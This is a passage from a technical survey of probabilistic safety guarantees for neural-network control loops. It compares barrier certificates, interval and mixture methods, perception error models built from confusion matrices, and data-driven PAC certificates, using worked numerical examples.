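For a fixed safe set, the failure probability grows linearly with the horizon, so a horizon ten times as long makes failure about ten times as likely. By the same law, keeping the failure probability fixed over that longer horizon requires only a slightly larger safe set, because the radius depends on the logarithm of the horizon. For the running loop without clipping, moving the boundary from 3 to 3.24 makes up for a tenfold horizon.

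The multiplicative barrier is a limited improvement because even a small a does not keep the bound on the failure probability low forever. Its condition bounds the expected next value of B by aB + β. For B = x²/9 in the running example, the resulting geometric series would level off at β/(1 − a) = 0.05, which can't bound the failure probability because that tends to 1. If the condition held everywhere, 0.05 would only bound the probability of being outside the safe set at one particular step.

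Chen and colleagues identify the difficulty by comparing the barrier with the exact recursion. On unsafe states the exact failure probability is always 1, so the bound must not shrink there. When a + β is below 1, the proof therefore has to replace a with 1 − β, which gives the multiplicative formula in the table. When a + β is at least 1 and a is below 1, the series can be used as it is, but its limit β/(1 − a) is at least 1. In both cases, if β is positive, the bound tends to a limit of at least 1 as the horizon grows. By the exit argument, this is unavoidable for the running example. Chen and colleagues also propose conditions that are less strict on unsafe states and give tighter finite-horizon bounds.

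### The example's bounds side by side

The last column gives the longest horizon for which each method can certify a failure probability of at most 1%.

| Method | 10 steps | 100 steps | Steps certified at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value, by numerical estimate | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 33,000 |
| Cutting the tails at 2 standard deviations | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Quadratic barrier, x²/9 | 0.28 | above 1 | 0 |
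| Worst single step, times N | 0.23 | above 1 | 0 |
| Three-cell interval chain | 0.098 | 0.85 | 2 |
| Probabilistic radius with L = 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.49 | 3 |
| ProbStars filtered at 0.001 | 0.0041 | 0.052 | about 20 |
| Barrier cosh(6x)/cosh(18) | 0.00031 | 0.0031 | about 320 |
| Mixture with cells of width 0.02, largest distance | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0075 | about 100 |

The truncation bound counts every draw beyond the cutoff at 2 standard deviations as a failure, although such draws are about 150,000 times as frequent as actual exits.

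The quadratic barrier's bound is loose for two reasons. First, it adds the largest expected growth, 1/36, at each of the ten steps. In the real loop the controller removes most of this growth, so the expected value after ten steps is only about 0.037. Second, the remaining gap, from 0.037 down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, comes from applying Markov's inequality to a function that rises too slowly towards the boundary. The cosh barrier is much steeper, but its bound still adds the expected growth at the worst state at every step, and that state is more than two long-run standard deviations from the centre.

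The worst-case bound adds 0.0228 for every step, which is the exit probability at x = 3, although the loop is almost never there. This is equivalent to using a barrier that is 0 on the safe set and 1 elsewhere. Laurenti and Lahijanian show how loose this bound can be with a random walk, x(k+1) = x(k) + w(k), whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The walk starts within 0.25 of zero and has to stay within 1 for ten steps. The exit probability at the boundary is 0.5, so the bound on the failure probability over ten steps is 5, which is above 1 and therefore certifies nothing. A polynomial barrier of degree 4 certifies a safety probability of 0.8275. The reflection principle for random walks gives at least 0.98, so the polynomial barrier still overstates the risk about tenfold.

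In the three-cell chain, value iteration moves the state to the worst point of its cell at every step, so in the long run the certified survival probability falls by 2% per step. Smaller cells make these moves shorter.

The probabilistic radius counts every state beyond 2 as a failure, which makes the long-run rate about 1,800 times too high, and the exponential inequality multiplies it by another nine. Filtered ProbStars also count nearly every state beyond 2 as a failure, but they avoid the factor of nine by using the exact Gaussian probability.

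The order of the methods changes with the horizon. Over ten steps the mixture is by far the best, but over 100 the cosh barrier beats it. The largest distance between the paired states grows by 0.01 per step, so at step 100 the analyst has to count everything beyond 2.01 as unsafe. Cells a tenth as wide would keep this distance below 0.1 for 100 steps, at the price of ten times as many cells.

### Experiments that vary the horizon

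Few published experiments change only the horizon. The clearest are the reach-avoid tests by Mazouz and colleagues. A run that reaches its target within 10 steps has also reached it within 20, so the true probability can't fall as the horizon grows, and any fall in the certified value comes from looseness in the bound.

| System | Certificate | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
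| Contracting linear, 2 dimensions | One polynomial, degree 20 | 0.84 | 0.79 | – |
| Same | One polynomial, degree 24 | 0.93 | 0.89 | – |
| Same | One polynomial per step, degree 10 | 0.87 | 0.95 | – |
| Same | One polynomial per step, degree 16 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Aircraft, 3 dimensions | One polynomial per step, degree 6 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

With a single polynomial, the certified probability falls by about 0.05 when the horizon doubles, as one would expect from a penalty of β per step. With a separate polynomial for each step, it rises, as the true probability should. The single-polynomial values are weaker evidence because the finite-horizon theorem behind them lacks a condition. Solver error also affects them. At degree 20, the 20-step search returned 0.79, even though it could have used the solution with β = 0 that gave 0.81 in the infinite-horizon search.

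The paper also gives aircraft results for a single polynomial, but the polynomial's degree rises from 10 to 20 to 24 as the horizon grows. The certified values of 0, 0 and 0.70 therefore do not isolate the effect of the horizon.

The better bounds take longer to compute. For the aircraft, computation time increases 19-fold from 10 steps to 30, close to the 22-fold increase expected from the worst-case estimate (N + 1)³.

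### Slowing the growth

A time-varying barrier also helps with plain safety, and we can write one by hand for the running loop without clipping. Let B(x, i) be the sum, over the current step and the next i steps, of the expected value of cosh(9x)/cosh(27) when the loop starts from x. This function is at least 1 outside the safe set. Moving one step forward removes the first term and leaves the rest unchanged in expectation, so every βᵢ is 0. The bound is therefore B(0, N), which is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ for ten steps, compared with 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ for the single cosh barrier. For 100 steps it is 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. The bound still grows linearly, as it must, but about a tenth as fast as the single barrier's.

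Contraction limits how long an old error matters. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* shows this in experiments that vary the uncertainty about the noise and the initial state separately. For a system of four connected tanks, adding 0.09 to the noise uncertainty raises the Wasserstein radius after 20 steps from 0.393 to 0.748. This increase is about four times the added amount, as a contraction factor near 0.75 would give. Making the initial uncertainty a hundred times larger changes the radius by only 0.001.

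For the neural network model of a pendulum, the same change in noise uncertainty raises the radius from about 0.61 to 2.49, an increase 21 times as large as the change itself. An extra initial error grows to about 1.1 times its size after 20 steps. Both figures fit a growth factor of about 1.004 per step. Accumulation over 20 steps is therefore almost exactly linear, although the paper describes it as exponential. Over 1,000 steps, the same factor would multiply an early error by roughly 80.

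The paper's own example of contraction is less convincing. The system shrinks the state by a factor of 0.8 and rotates it by 22.5 degrees, in one direction on the left half of the plane and in the other on the right. As printed, the map jumps at the dividing line, so nearby states on opposite sides of it land far apart. No Lipschitz constant below 1 holds across the line, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply. A controller that switches between modes can cause the same problem, even when every mode contracts on its own.

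## Replacing a perception network by a probabilistic error model

Every bound so far assumes that the controller reads the true state. Many controllers receive only a camera image, and a perception network estimates the state from it. The transition kernel of such a loop depends on which images each state can produce in all light and weather, and nobody has a usable model of that. Camera models exist for particular tasks such as following a road, but Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues point out in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) that these are hard to extend to visually complex scenes.

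The usual solution is to replace the camera and the network in the model with a probability table. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) defines α(s, s′) as the probability that the network reports state s′ when the true state is s. The size of the table depends on the number of possible reports, so a network with millions of weights is no harder to handle than a tiny one. But the guarantee then depends on data about the network instead of a proof about its weights.

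### From labelled images to a Markov chain

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the basic construction:

1. Divide the true states into finitely many classes and collect images labelled with the correct class.
2. Run the network on the images and count how often it reports each class for each true class. These counts form a confusion matrix. Dividing them by the number of images in the true class gives probabilities.
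3. For each state of the system and each possible report, work out the controller's action and the next state, and add the report's probability to that transition.
4. Give the resulting Markov chain to a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm, which computes the probability of failure.

In their example, a car approaches a sidewalk at speed 10 and must stop beside it if a pedestrian is there. The car can slow down by only one unit per step, so it has to slow down at ten steps in a row. The network labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15 and as an empty sidewalk with probability 3/15. Either of the first two labels makes the car slow down, but only the correct one brings it to a halt at the last step. The car therefore stops in the right place with probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089. (The paper prints 0.895, which is ten times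 too high.)

Badithela and colleagues also varied the network's recall (the share of real pedestrians it recognises) and its precision (the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct). Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when nobody was there, which the requirements forbid. Maximising either score alone therefore cannot satisfy all the requirements.

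### The taxiing study

Păsăreanu and colleagues studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from a colour image. They sorted these estimates into five positions and three headings, and computed the confusion matrices from 11,108 labelled images. This is the one for heading:

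| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 metres from the centre line or more than 35 degrees off course. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the failure probabilities without listing them, but they print the whole model. Running it from the centre line with a straight heading gives these probabilities:

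| Moves | Leaves the taxiway | Same, with run-time check | Turns too far | Same, with run-time check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Most of the early failures begin when the network reports a straight heading as left, an error with probability 0.304 in the matrix. The controller then steers right, which leaves the aircraft right of the line and heading right. At the next step, the controller steers right again with probability 0.037, and the model counts this as a turn of more than 35 degrees. The model is coarse, with only three headings, so a single wrong command can be enough for a failure, and these figures are poor estimates for a real aircraft.

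The run-time check uses rules about neuron values that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. It rejects 1,983 of the 11,108 images. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row, it aborts. On the accepted images, heading accuracy is 76% and position accuracy is 66%, compared with 70% and 62% without the check.

Each image fails the check with probability 0.179, so in the model the chance of ten rejections is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per step. But the ten images come from almost the same place in the same light. If a rejected image always led to another rejection, the system would abort at 18% of the steps. The low abort rate therefore depends on the assumption that errors in successive images are independent given the true state.

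The model also treats the errors in position and heading as independent, although both estimates come from the same image. A joint confusion matrix would remove this assumption, but it would require estimating 225 entries instead of 34 from the same set of images.

### When one error predicts the next

Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 5% of frames and a car crashes after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the obstacle in five given consecutive frames is 0.05⁵ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector misses either every frame or none, the probability is 5%.

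A simple model covers the cases between independent and perfectly correlated frames. Let r be the correlation between successive frames, and let each frame depend only on the one before. After a miss, the next frame is a miss with probability 0.05 + 0.95r, so five consecutive frames are all misses with probability 0.05 × (0.05 + 0.95r)⁴.

| Correlation r | Probability of five misses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
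| 0.1 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 0.0038 |
| 0.9 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.05 |

A correlation of only r = 0.1 makes five misses 70 times as likely as they would be if misses were independent. A confusion matrix contains no information about r because it counts images one at a time.

The same effect appears in the running example. Suppose the controller receives the state with a Gaussian error v of standard deviation 0.6. Without clipping, the loop is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.5v(k) + w(k). With a perfect sensor, the long-run probability of being outside the safe set at a given step is 2 × 10⁻⁷. It rises to 8 × 10⁻⁶ if v takes a new independent value at each step. If v keeps the same value for the whole run, the probability is 3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 40 times higher than with independent errors, because the state settles around −v instead of zero.

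Dependence can also reduce the risk. In the car and pedestrian example, success requires a suitable label in ten successive frames. If the network gave the same label in all ten, the car would stop with probability 10/15 ≈ 0.67 instead of 0.089. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the risk when a single error is enough to cause a failure, but underestimates it when a failure takes many errors in a row.

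Lasting causes of error, such as glare, could also make the true error rate in the two outermost positions higher than the rate in the confusion matrix, even if the images from each position are a fair sample of all weather. Only 1,027 of the taxiing images show the aircraft in one of those positions, and whoever collected them may have put it there on purpose. In operation, an aircraft gets that far from the line mainly because the network has already made errors, so glare is more likely there than in the data.

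### Models with memory

One remedy is to let the error rate depend on recent outputs as well as on the state. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues do this in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) for a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. The object detector YOLO processes each frame, and the brakes respond if it detects the obstacle in at least two of the last three. The probability of a detection depends on the distance, in bins of 10 metres, and on the last three outcomes. Eight possible histories and about 20 bins give some 160 probabilities, which the paper estimates from 180,500 frames recorded in 500 simulated approaches.

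A model with a three-frame memory gives an accurate probability for an unbroken series of misses. Suppose that glare affects 10% of runs and raises the miss rate in them from 1% to 41%, so that the average is still 5%. The true probability of five misses in a row is then 0.0012, and the model gives almost exactly the same value. But because its memory is so short, three detections in a row, which occur a fifth of the time even in glare, bring the model's miss rate back down to 2%, while the true rate in a run with glare is still 41%.

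When an environment condition such as glare persists, the error model must include that condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate probability table for each environment condition and combines each table with the controller and dynamics in PRISM. In the glare example, five misses have probability 0.012 in glare and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. Averaging over all the images would hide this difference.

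Memory makes the model larger, and the checker already has to consider the worst of several possible next cells for each cell of distances and speeds. Cleaveland and colleagues reduce the amount of computation in the 2021 paper by assuming monotonic safety, meaning here that a car farther from the obstacle, or a slower one, is at least as safe. They delete every transition to a cell that is safer than another possible successor. They prove that this does not change the minimum probability of safety if the assumption holds, and it made model checking about ten times faster in their tests.

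The monotonic safety assumption can fail because detection improves at short range. In one of their counterexamples, a car travels at 11 metres per second, can slow by 10 metres per second in each one-second step, and detects an obstacle at distance d with probability 1 − d/20 (with d rounded up). It stops in time with probability 0.315 from 13 metres but only 0.296 from 14. They report, however, that the trimmed models did not overestimate safety in their experiments. Monotonic safety doesn't directly address dependence between frames, but it helps make models with memory computationally tractable.

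### Intervals for the error rates

The entries of a confusion matrix are estimates, so a chain built from them does not give a sound bound. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also used FACT, a tool that derives a formula for the failure probability in terms of the unknown entries and optimises it over their confidence intervals. With fixed entries, PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for 29 moves, but FACT could not analyse more than three moves within two hours.

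To get that far, they left out transitions that never occurred in the data. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the report "right", but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.0014. At that rate, an aircraft that is left of the line and heading left would turn too far on its next move with probability 0.0009 instead of 0.00004. Leaving out these transitions changed the overall result very little in the one case where they computed it both with and without them.

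In the 2025 paper, Cleaveland and colleagues build an interval Markov decision process, which model checkers can analyse much faster. They divide the state space into bins and proceed as follows:

1. Compute a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the detection probability in each bin. For an overall confidence of 1 − α with m bins, each interval has confidence 1 − α/m, so by the union bound all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − α.
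2. Fit a logistic regression to all the data and compute how much the fitted detection probability varies within each bin.
3. Extend the interval by that amount at both ends.

The third step is needed because the data determine only the average detection probability in a bin, while the car may be at the bin's worst point. If the probability varies by at most d within the bin, it is within d of the average at every point, so the extended interval covers the probability at every point. The theorem assumes that the logistic regression does not underestimate this variation, but the method does not check this assumption.

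They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with about 181,000 frames from 500 approaches at a steady 6 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of 500 further runs, which started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. This puts the true crash probability between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence. The full method's range contained this interval for every bin width. Without the third step, the method worked only for narrow bins, and models built from plain estimates never contained the true value.

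The Clopper–Pearson formula assumes independent observations, but successive frames from one approach are not independent. With bins 5 metres wide, each approach contributes eight or nine frames to a bin, so a bin contains about 4,300 frames from only 500 approaches. If all the frames from one approach agreed, the effective sample would be 500 and a correct interval would be about three times as wide. Treating each approach as one observation would avoid this problem.

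Intervals on the miss rate also do little to account for dependence between misses while the system runs. With 50 misses in 1,000 independent frames and 20 bins, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 7.4%. Adding 3 percentage points for variation within the bin gives 10.4%. If misses are independent, five in a row then have probability 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. This is about 40 times the estimate from the observed 5% rate, but far below the 5% probability for fully correlated misses.

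An interval model gives a sound bound for dependent frames if, at every step, the interval contains the probability of a miss given the entire past. The worst-case recursion then uses that probability whenever it is the most harmful in the interval. If misses are fully correlated, however, one miss makes the next certain, so the interval would have to extend to 1. If an engineer could show that the probability of another miss never exceeds 0.5, whatever happened before, five misses in a row would have probability at most 0.05 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.003.

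### Confidence and failure probability

Such an analysis computes an upper bound on the failure probability of a run, which holds with confidence 1 − α over the collection of the data. Suppose an engineer approves a system only if this bound is at most b. The bound is wrong with probability at most α, and the failure probability could then be as high as 1. If the bound is correct, an approved system fails on its next run with probability at most b. The chance that the engineer approves the system and its next run fails is therefore at most α + b.

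For b = 10⁻⁶ and the customary α = 0.05, this sum is about 0.05, almost all of it from uncertainty about the data. The sum describes the whole procedure, including data collection, not the failure probability of one particular system, which stays the same from run to run.

Higher confidence requires little extra data. If the network makes no errors on n independent images, the upper confidence limit on its error rate is about ln(1/α)/n, which is 3/n for α = 0.05 and 14/n for α = 10⁻⁶. Certifying a very low error rate requires much more data, since a limit of 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence takes three million images without an error.

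When errors last for a whole run, n must be the number of runs, not images. After 500 runs without a lasting failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence only that such failures affect fewer than 0.6% of runs, however many images each run contains.

### Images unlike the data

All these confidence statements assume that the images in operation come from the same distribution as the data used to build the model. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption and leave removing it to future work. If the miss rate is 5% by day and 30% at night, a model built from daytime images gives a probability of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ for five misses in a row, whereas the probability at night is 0.0024 even if frames are independent. More daytime images would only narrow the confidence interval around the daytime rate, which is wrong at night.

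If, for every state, the image distributions in the data and in operation differ by at most t in total variation distance, no entry of the confusion matrix changes by more than t. The analyst can then account for the change by widening every interval by t. But t is hard to estimate for camera images, and even a t of 0.05 would raise an upper bound of 5% on the miss rate to 10%.

The system can instead update the model as conditions change. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan et al., 2025) evaluates a robot's collision predictor on a window of new data, puts the new confusion matrix into the Markov chain and recomputes the controller's parameters. This extends an idea from DeepDECS (Calinescu et al.), which uses confusion matrices to construct controllers with safety guarantees. The new matrix requires labelled images, and the robot relies on the old error rates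 until the update is complete. The predictor can't work during an update, so Fan et al. add a redundant component.

### Worst-case error sets

A set-based model avoids the question of dependence by bounding the error. It assumes that the estimate never differs from the true state by more than a given amount, which may vary by region, and allows the error to take the most harmful value within that bound at every step.

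Suppose the error in the running example never exceeds 0.6. Without clipping, each error moves the next state by at most 0.3, and this shift halves at every later step, so the total shift never exceeds 0.6. The state can leave the safe set only if the same loop without errors would be more than 2.4 from zero, and the probability of that is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per step. This bound holds however the errors depend on each other or on the weather.

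It is difficult to prove that the error stays in the set for every image. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that some perception abstractions of this type have no soundness proof, and that others have only a probabilistic guarantee, which does not carry over to the whole system's safety. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) searches for simulated runs that violate the safety property, uses them to refine a simple model of the perception errors, and designs a controller that tolerates those errors. It found safe controllers for lane keeping and automatic braking in simulation, but a search that finds no further violations does not prove that none exist.

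If the error leaves the set with probability at most q in each frame, the union bound adds at most Nq to the failure probability over N steps, as it does for noise tails. The errors need not be independent across frames, but the bound q must hold for the images that arise in the loop, including those that follow earlier errors. To add at most 10⁻⁴ over N = 100 steps, q must be at most 10⁻⁶, and showing this again takes about three million images in which the error stays in the set.

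For an object detector, even a small q may be unattainable, because missing an obstacle is an ordinary error. A set that includes misses must allow a miss in every frame, so in the worst case the car never brakes.

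## What each guarantee assumes

Papers on these methods use the word "guarantee" for results of very different strength:

- A proof in real arithmetic holds if every number in the calculation is exact.
- A proof that survives rounding also bounds the errors that the computer makes in floating-point arithmetic.
- A numerical integral comes with an estimate of its error, but no proof.
- A confidence statement holds with a stated probability over the random data behind it.
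- An empirical estimate, such as a failure rate in simulation, may be too low by an unknown amount.

Many papers prove one of these guarantees, but their programs compute a weaker one. The theories behind ProbStars and BaB-prob are both exact. However, StarV, which implements ProbStars, produces estimates because it integrates numerically, and BaB-prob produces confidence statements because it samples. The radius that Liu and colleagues compute for their aircraft is an empirical estimate because its constants come from simulation. The certificates of Kong and colleagues are proofs in up to five dimensions and confidence statements in ten.

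The implementation matches the proof most closely when the calculation needs only bounds on the network and values of the normal distribution function Φ. This is true of methods that truncate the noise distribution's tails, interval Markov chains for Gaussian noise, Gaussian-mixture methods, and verifiers that split the input into boxes. Sum-of-squares barriers also rest on a proof in real arithmetic, but the solver meets its conditions only to within a numerical tolerance. For methods that use perception models, the guarantee holds at best with a stated level of confidence.

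### Rounding errors

The solver Z3, which Abate, Edwards and colleagues use to check their certificates, works in exact arithmetic, so it makes no rounding errors. Interval arithmetic keeps a proof valid by rounding every operation outwards. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes JuliaReach, a tool for neural control loops that encloses the plant's motion with interval arithmetic and Taylor polynomials. The whole proof is valid despite rounding only if the step through the network also rounds outwards.

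We can calculate how much a solver's tolerance raises the failure bound from a barrier certificate. Suppose each of the four conditions holds only up to an error e. Adding e to the barrier and to β restores them all and raises the bound by (N + 2)e. Over ten steps, the increase is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for e = 10⁻⁸ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for e = 10⁻⁶. The larger increase is five times the true ten-step failure probability of the running example.

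This repair works only on a bounded region, because the effect of a small coefficient error grows with x. For a condition on the whole space, the analyst can check the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, which represents the polynomial as a sum of squares. If that eigenvalue exceeds the size of the error, the corrected matrix still has no negative eigenvalue, so the polynomial is exactly a sum of squares.

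The controller also makes rounding errors when it runs. In the running example, an error of 10⁻⁶ in the control changes the chance of jumping from the centre over the upper boundary by about one part in 80,000. Additive noise makes the failure probability a smooth function of the control, so errors of this size have little effect on it.

### When the noise is not exactly Gaussian

Errors in the noise model matter far more. Most of the bounds assume noise that is Gaussian, independent from step to step and of known covariance. Here is the probability that the running example leaves the safe set in one step, for four kinds of noise with mean zero:

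| Noise | From the centre, x = 0 | From the edge, x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.023 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.6 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.048 |
| Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.00057 | 0.025 |
| Worst distribution with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.20 |

Raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the single-step probability nearly 300-fold near the centre, where the loop almost always is, but only doubles it at the edge, where it is highest. In the loop without clipping, the long-run chance of being outside at a given step rises from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Replacing the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed Student's t distribution of the same variance raises the risk at the centre almost 300,000-fold. Checking only the mean and covariance of the recorded noise would not reveal this difference.

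Dependence between draws has a similar effect. If successive draws keep their standard deviation of 0.5 but have a correlation of 0.5, the long-run probability for the loop without clipping is 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, about 280 times the value for independent draws.

The barriers rely on the Gaussian assumption to different degrees. The expected next value of x²/9 depends only on the mean and variance of the noise, so the ten-step bound of 0.28 from this barrier holds for every distribution in the table with standard deviation 0.5. The bound also holds for dependent draws, as long as the noise has mean zero and variance at most 0.25 given the past. The bound of 0.00031 from cosh(6x)/cosh(18) requires sub-Gaussian noise, which rules out Student's t.

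The steep cosh barrier is also sensitive to the variance. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the quadratic barrier's bound rises to 0.40, but the cosh barrier's expected growth at x = 3 rises to 0.62 and its certificate no longer gives a useful bound. A flatter barrier, cosh(4.2x)/cosh(12.6), restores a ten-step bound of 0.0049. A steep barrier should therefore come with a margin on the variance.

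### Bounds for a whole set of distributions

The simplest remedy is to prove the bound for every distribution in a set that probably contains the true one. If the engineer is sure the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most 0.6, the second row of the table is the worst case.

A guarantee over a Wasserstein ball, the set of all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of an assumed one, doesn't require the noise to be Gaussian. The Gaussians with standard deviations 0.5 and 0.6 are 0.1 apart in root mean square distance, so a ball of radius 0.1 around the first contains both. For a single step from the centre, the margin argument used for Gaussian mixtures gives a failure bound of 0.0064, about 11,000 times the failure probability under the wider Gaussian. The bound is fairly tight, because moving the outermost 0.4% of the assumed Gaussian's mass to just beyond ±3 gives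 a distribution that is still in the ball and fails with probability 0.004.

*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) allows the dependence between inputs to be uncertain as well. An interval belief structure describes one input by a list of intervals, each with a lower and an upper limit on its probability. A copula is the function that combines the distributions of single variables into a joint distribution, and an imprecise copula gives only lower and upper limits on that function. Suppose two gust components each exceed a threshold with probability 0.05. The probability that both do is 0.0025 if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.05 if their dependence is unknown.

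The algorithm carries these intervals through the network layer by layer. For a weighted sum, it adds every combination of input intervals and uses the copula limits to bound each combination's probability. At a ReLU, it merges the intervals that reach zero or below into one. The lower bound on the safety probability comes from the output intervals that lie wholly inside the safe set, and the upper bound comes from those that touch it. Both bounds hold for every distribution compatible with the inputs.

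So far this is theory for one pass through a network, and Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues leave the implementation to future work. The number of intervals will be a problem. Five inputs with ten intervals each give 100,000 combinations for every neuron in the first layer. If five such neurons feed the next layer and no intervals are merged, each neuron there has 10²⁵ combinations.

### Certificates from samples of the noise

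Recorded noise can also replace the assumed distribution. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, assume known dynamics and independent noise draws from an unknown distribution on a bounded set. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees of this form. They look for a function h that is at most 0 outside the safe set and satisfies

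h(f(x, d)) ≥ γh(x)

for every safe state x and every recorded draw d, with a fixed γ between 0 and 1. (Here f gives the next state, noise included.) If h is positive now and the next draw satisfies the inequality, h is still positive at the next step, so the state is still safe.

A fresh draw may violate an inequality that all the recorded draws satisfy. Scenario optimisation, a theory of optimisation under sampled constraints, limits how often this happens. If h depends linearly on m coefficients and the number of draws M satisfies

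M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m),

then, with confidence 1 − δ, a fresh draw violates the inequality at some state with probability at most ε. From every safe state with h > 0, the system therefore stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k.

A degree-4 polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients, so ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 require 4,382 draws. These certify five steps with probability 0.951. A failure probability of 10⁻⁶ over ten steps would require about 440 million draws, and each draw adds a constraint to the semidefinite program. In a two-dimensional test, lowering ε from 0.5 to 0.01 already raised the total time from 3.5 to 463 seconds.

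The assumption of bounded noise seems removable here. The argument needs h ≤ 0 only where a draw might send the state, so a function with h ≤ 0 everywhere outside the safe set would also work for Gaussian noise. Such a function is hard to find because h must withstand every recorded draw. In the running example, no part of the safe set can withstand repeated noise larger than 1, and 4.55% of draws are larger. Even at ε = 0.5, a quadratic h needs 40 draws, and the chance that all 40 stay within 1 is only about 16%. Wu and colleagues had the same problem with a jet-engine model and found no certificate even at ε = 0.99.

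Their alternative uses an ordinary barrier but replaces its expected next value with an average over the draws plus a margin τ. For the jet engine, this gives an expected growth of 0.048 per step, compared with 0.038 when they assume the distribution is known. The difference is the margin, τ = 0.01. With the settings of their first example (δ = 0.001, τ = 0.01 and coefficients of total size up to 8), the theorem requires at least 21 million draws, and τ = 10⁻⁶ would require about 2 × 10¹⁵. The guarantee also covers only one step, and its confidence applies to each starting state separately.

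For an infinite horizon, Wu and colleagues use the sampled inequality only until the state enters a robust invariant set. The safety probability is then at least (1 − ε)^K, where K is the maximum number of steps needed to reach that set. In one example, the largest invariant set fills 10% of the safe set, and the samples extend the certified region to about 86% of it. From one starting point, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 0.94, while the finite-time bound with the same ε = 0.03 falls below 0.05 after 100 steps. The multipliers in a sum-of-squares program can count as extra coefficients and raise the number of samples needed, so Wu and colleagues fix them beforehand on separate data.

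Choosing a certificate and checking it with the same samples can invalidate the confidence statement. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, question several earlier papers that apply Chebyshev's inequality this way, because the inequality holds for a certificate fixed in advance. If 1,000 invalid certificates each have a 1% chance of passing the check by luck, about ten will pass, and an optimiser is likely to pick one of them.

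Wu and colleagues' method does not require knowing the dynamics or the noise distribution and uses only recorded transitions. With confidence 1 − δ, at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the safe states stay safe for one more step with probability at least 1 − α₂. By Markov's inequality, the scenario formula with ε = α₁α₂ gives a sufficient number of transitions, about 440,000 for α₁ = α₂ = 0.01 and 15 coefficients. Wu and colleagues suggest applying the guarantee again at every step. But the fraction is measured by volume, and a controller may keep the state in the 1% of the safe set that the guarantee leaves out.

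*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) estimates the transition probabilities of a Markov abstraction directly from data. It allows noise as heavy-tailed as the Cauchy distribution, which has no variance. Its guarantee is asymptotic, with an error that shrinks like n^(−1/(3+d)) for n data points in d dimensions. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes 100,000 times as much data in two dimensions and ten million times as much in four.

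### The methods side by side

In the table, "kept" means the calculation includes the whole noise distribution. The dimension is the number of state variables, or the number of network inputs for methods that analyse a single pass.

| Method | Dynamics and networks | Noise | Unbounded tails | Claim covers | Largest test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the tails | Any that a reachability tool can enclose | Known tail mass | Dropped, counted as failure | Horizon | Depends on the tool | Tail mass at every step |
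| Probabilistic radius | Known Lipschitz constant | Sub-Gaussian | Exponential bound | One time or horizon | 6, no network | Loose constants for networks |
| ProbStars | Piecewise linear | Gaussian | Dropped, counted as failure | Horizon | 10,000, no network | Number of sets |
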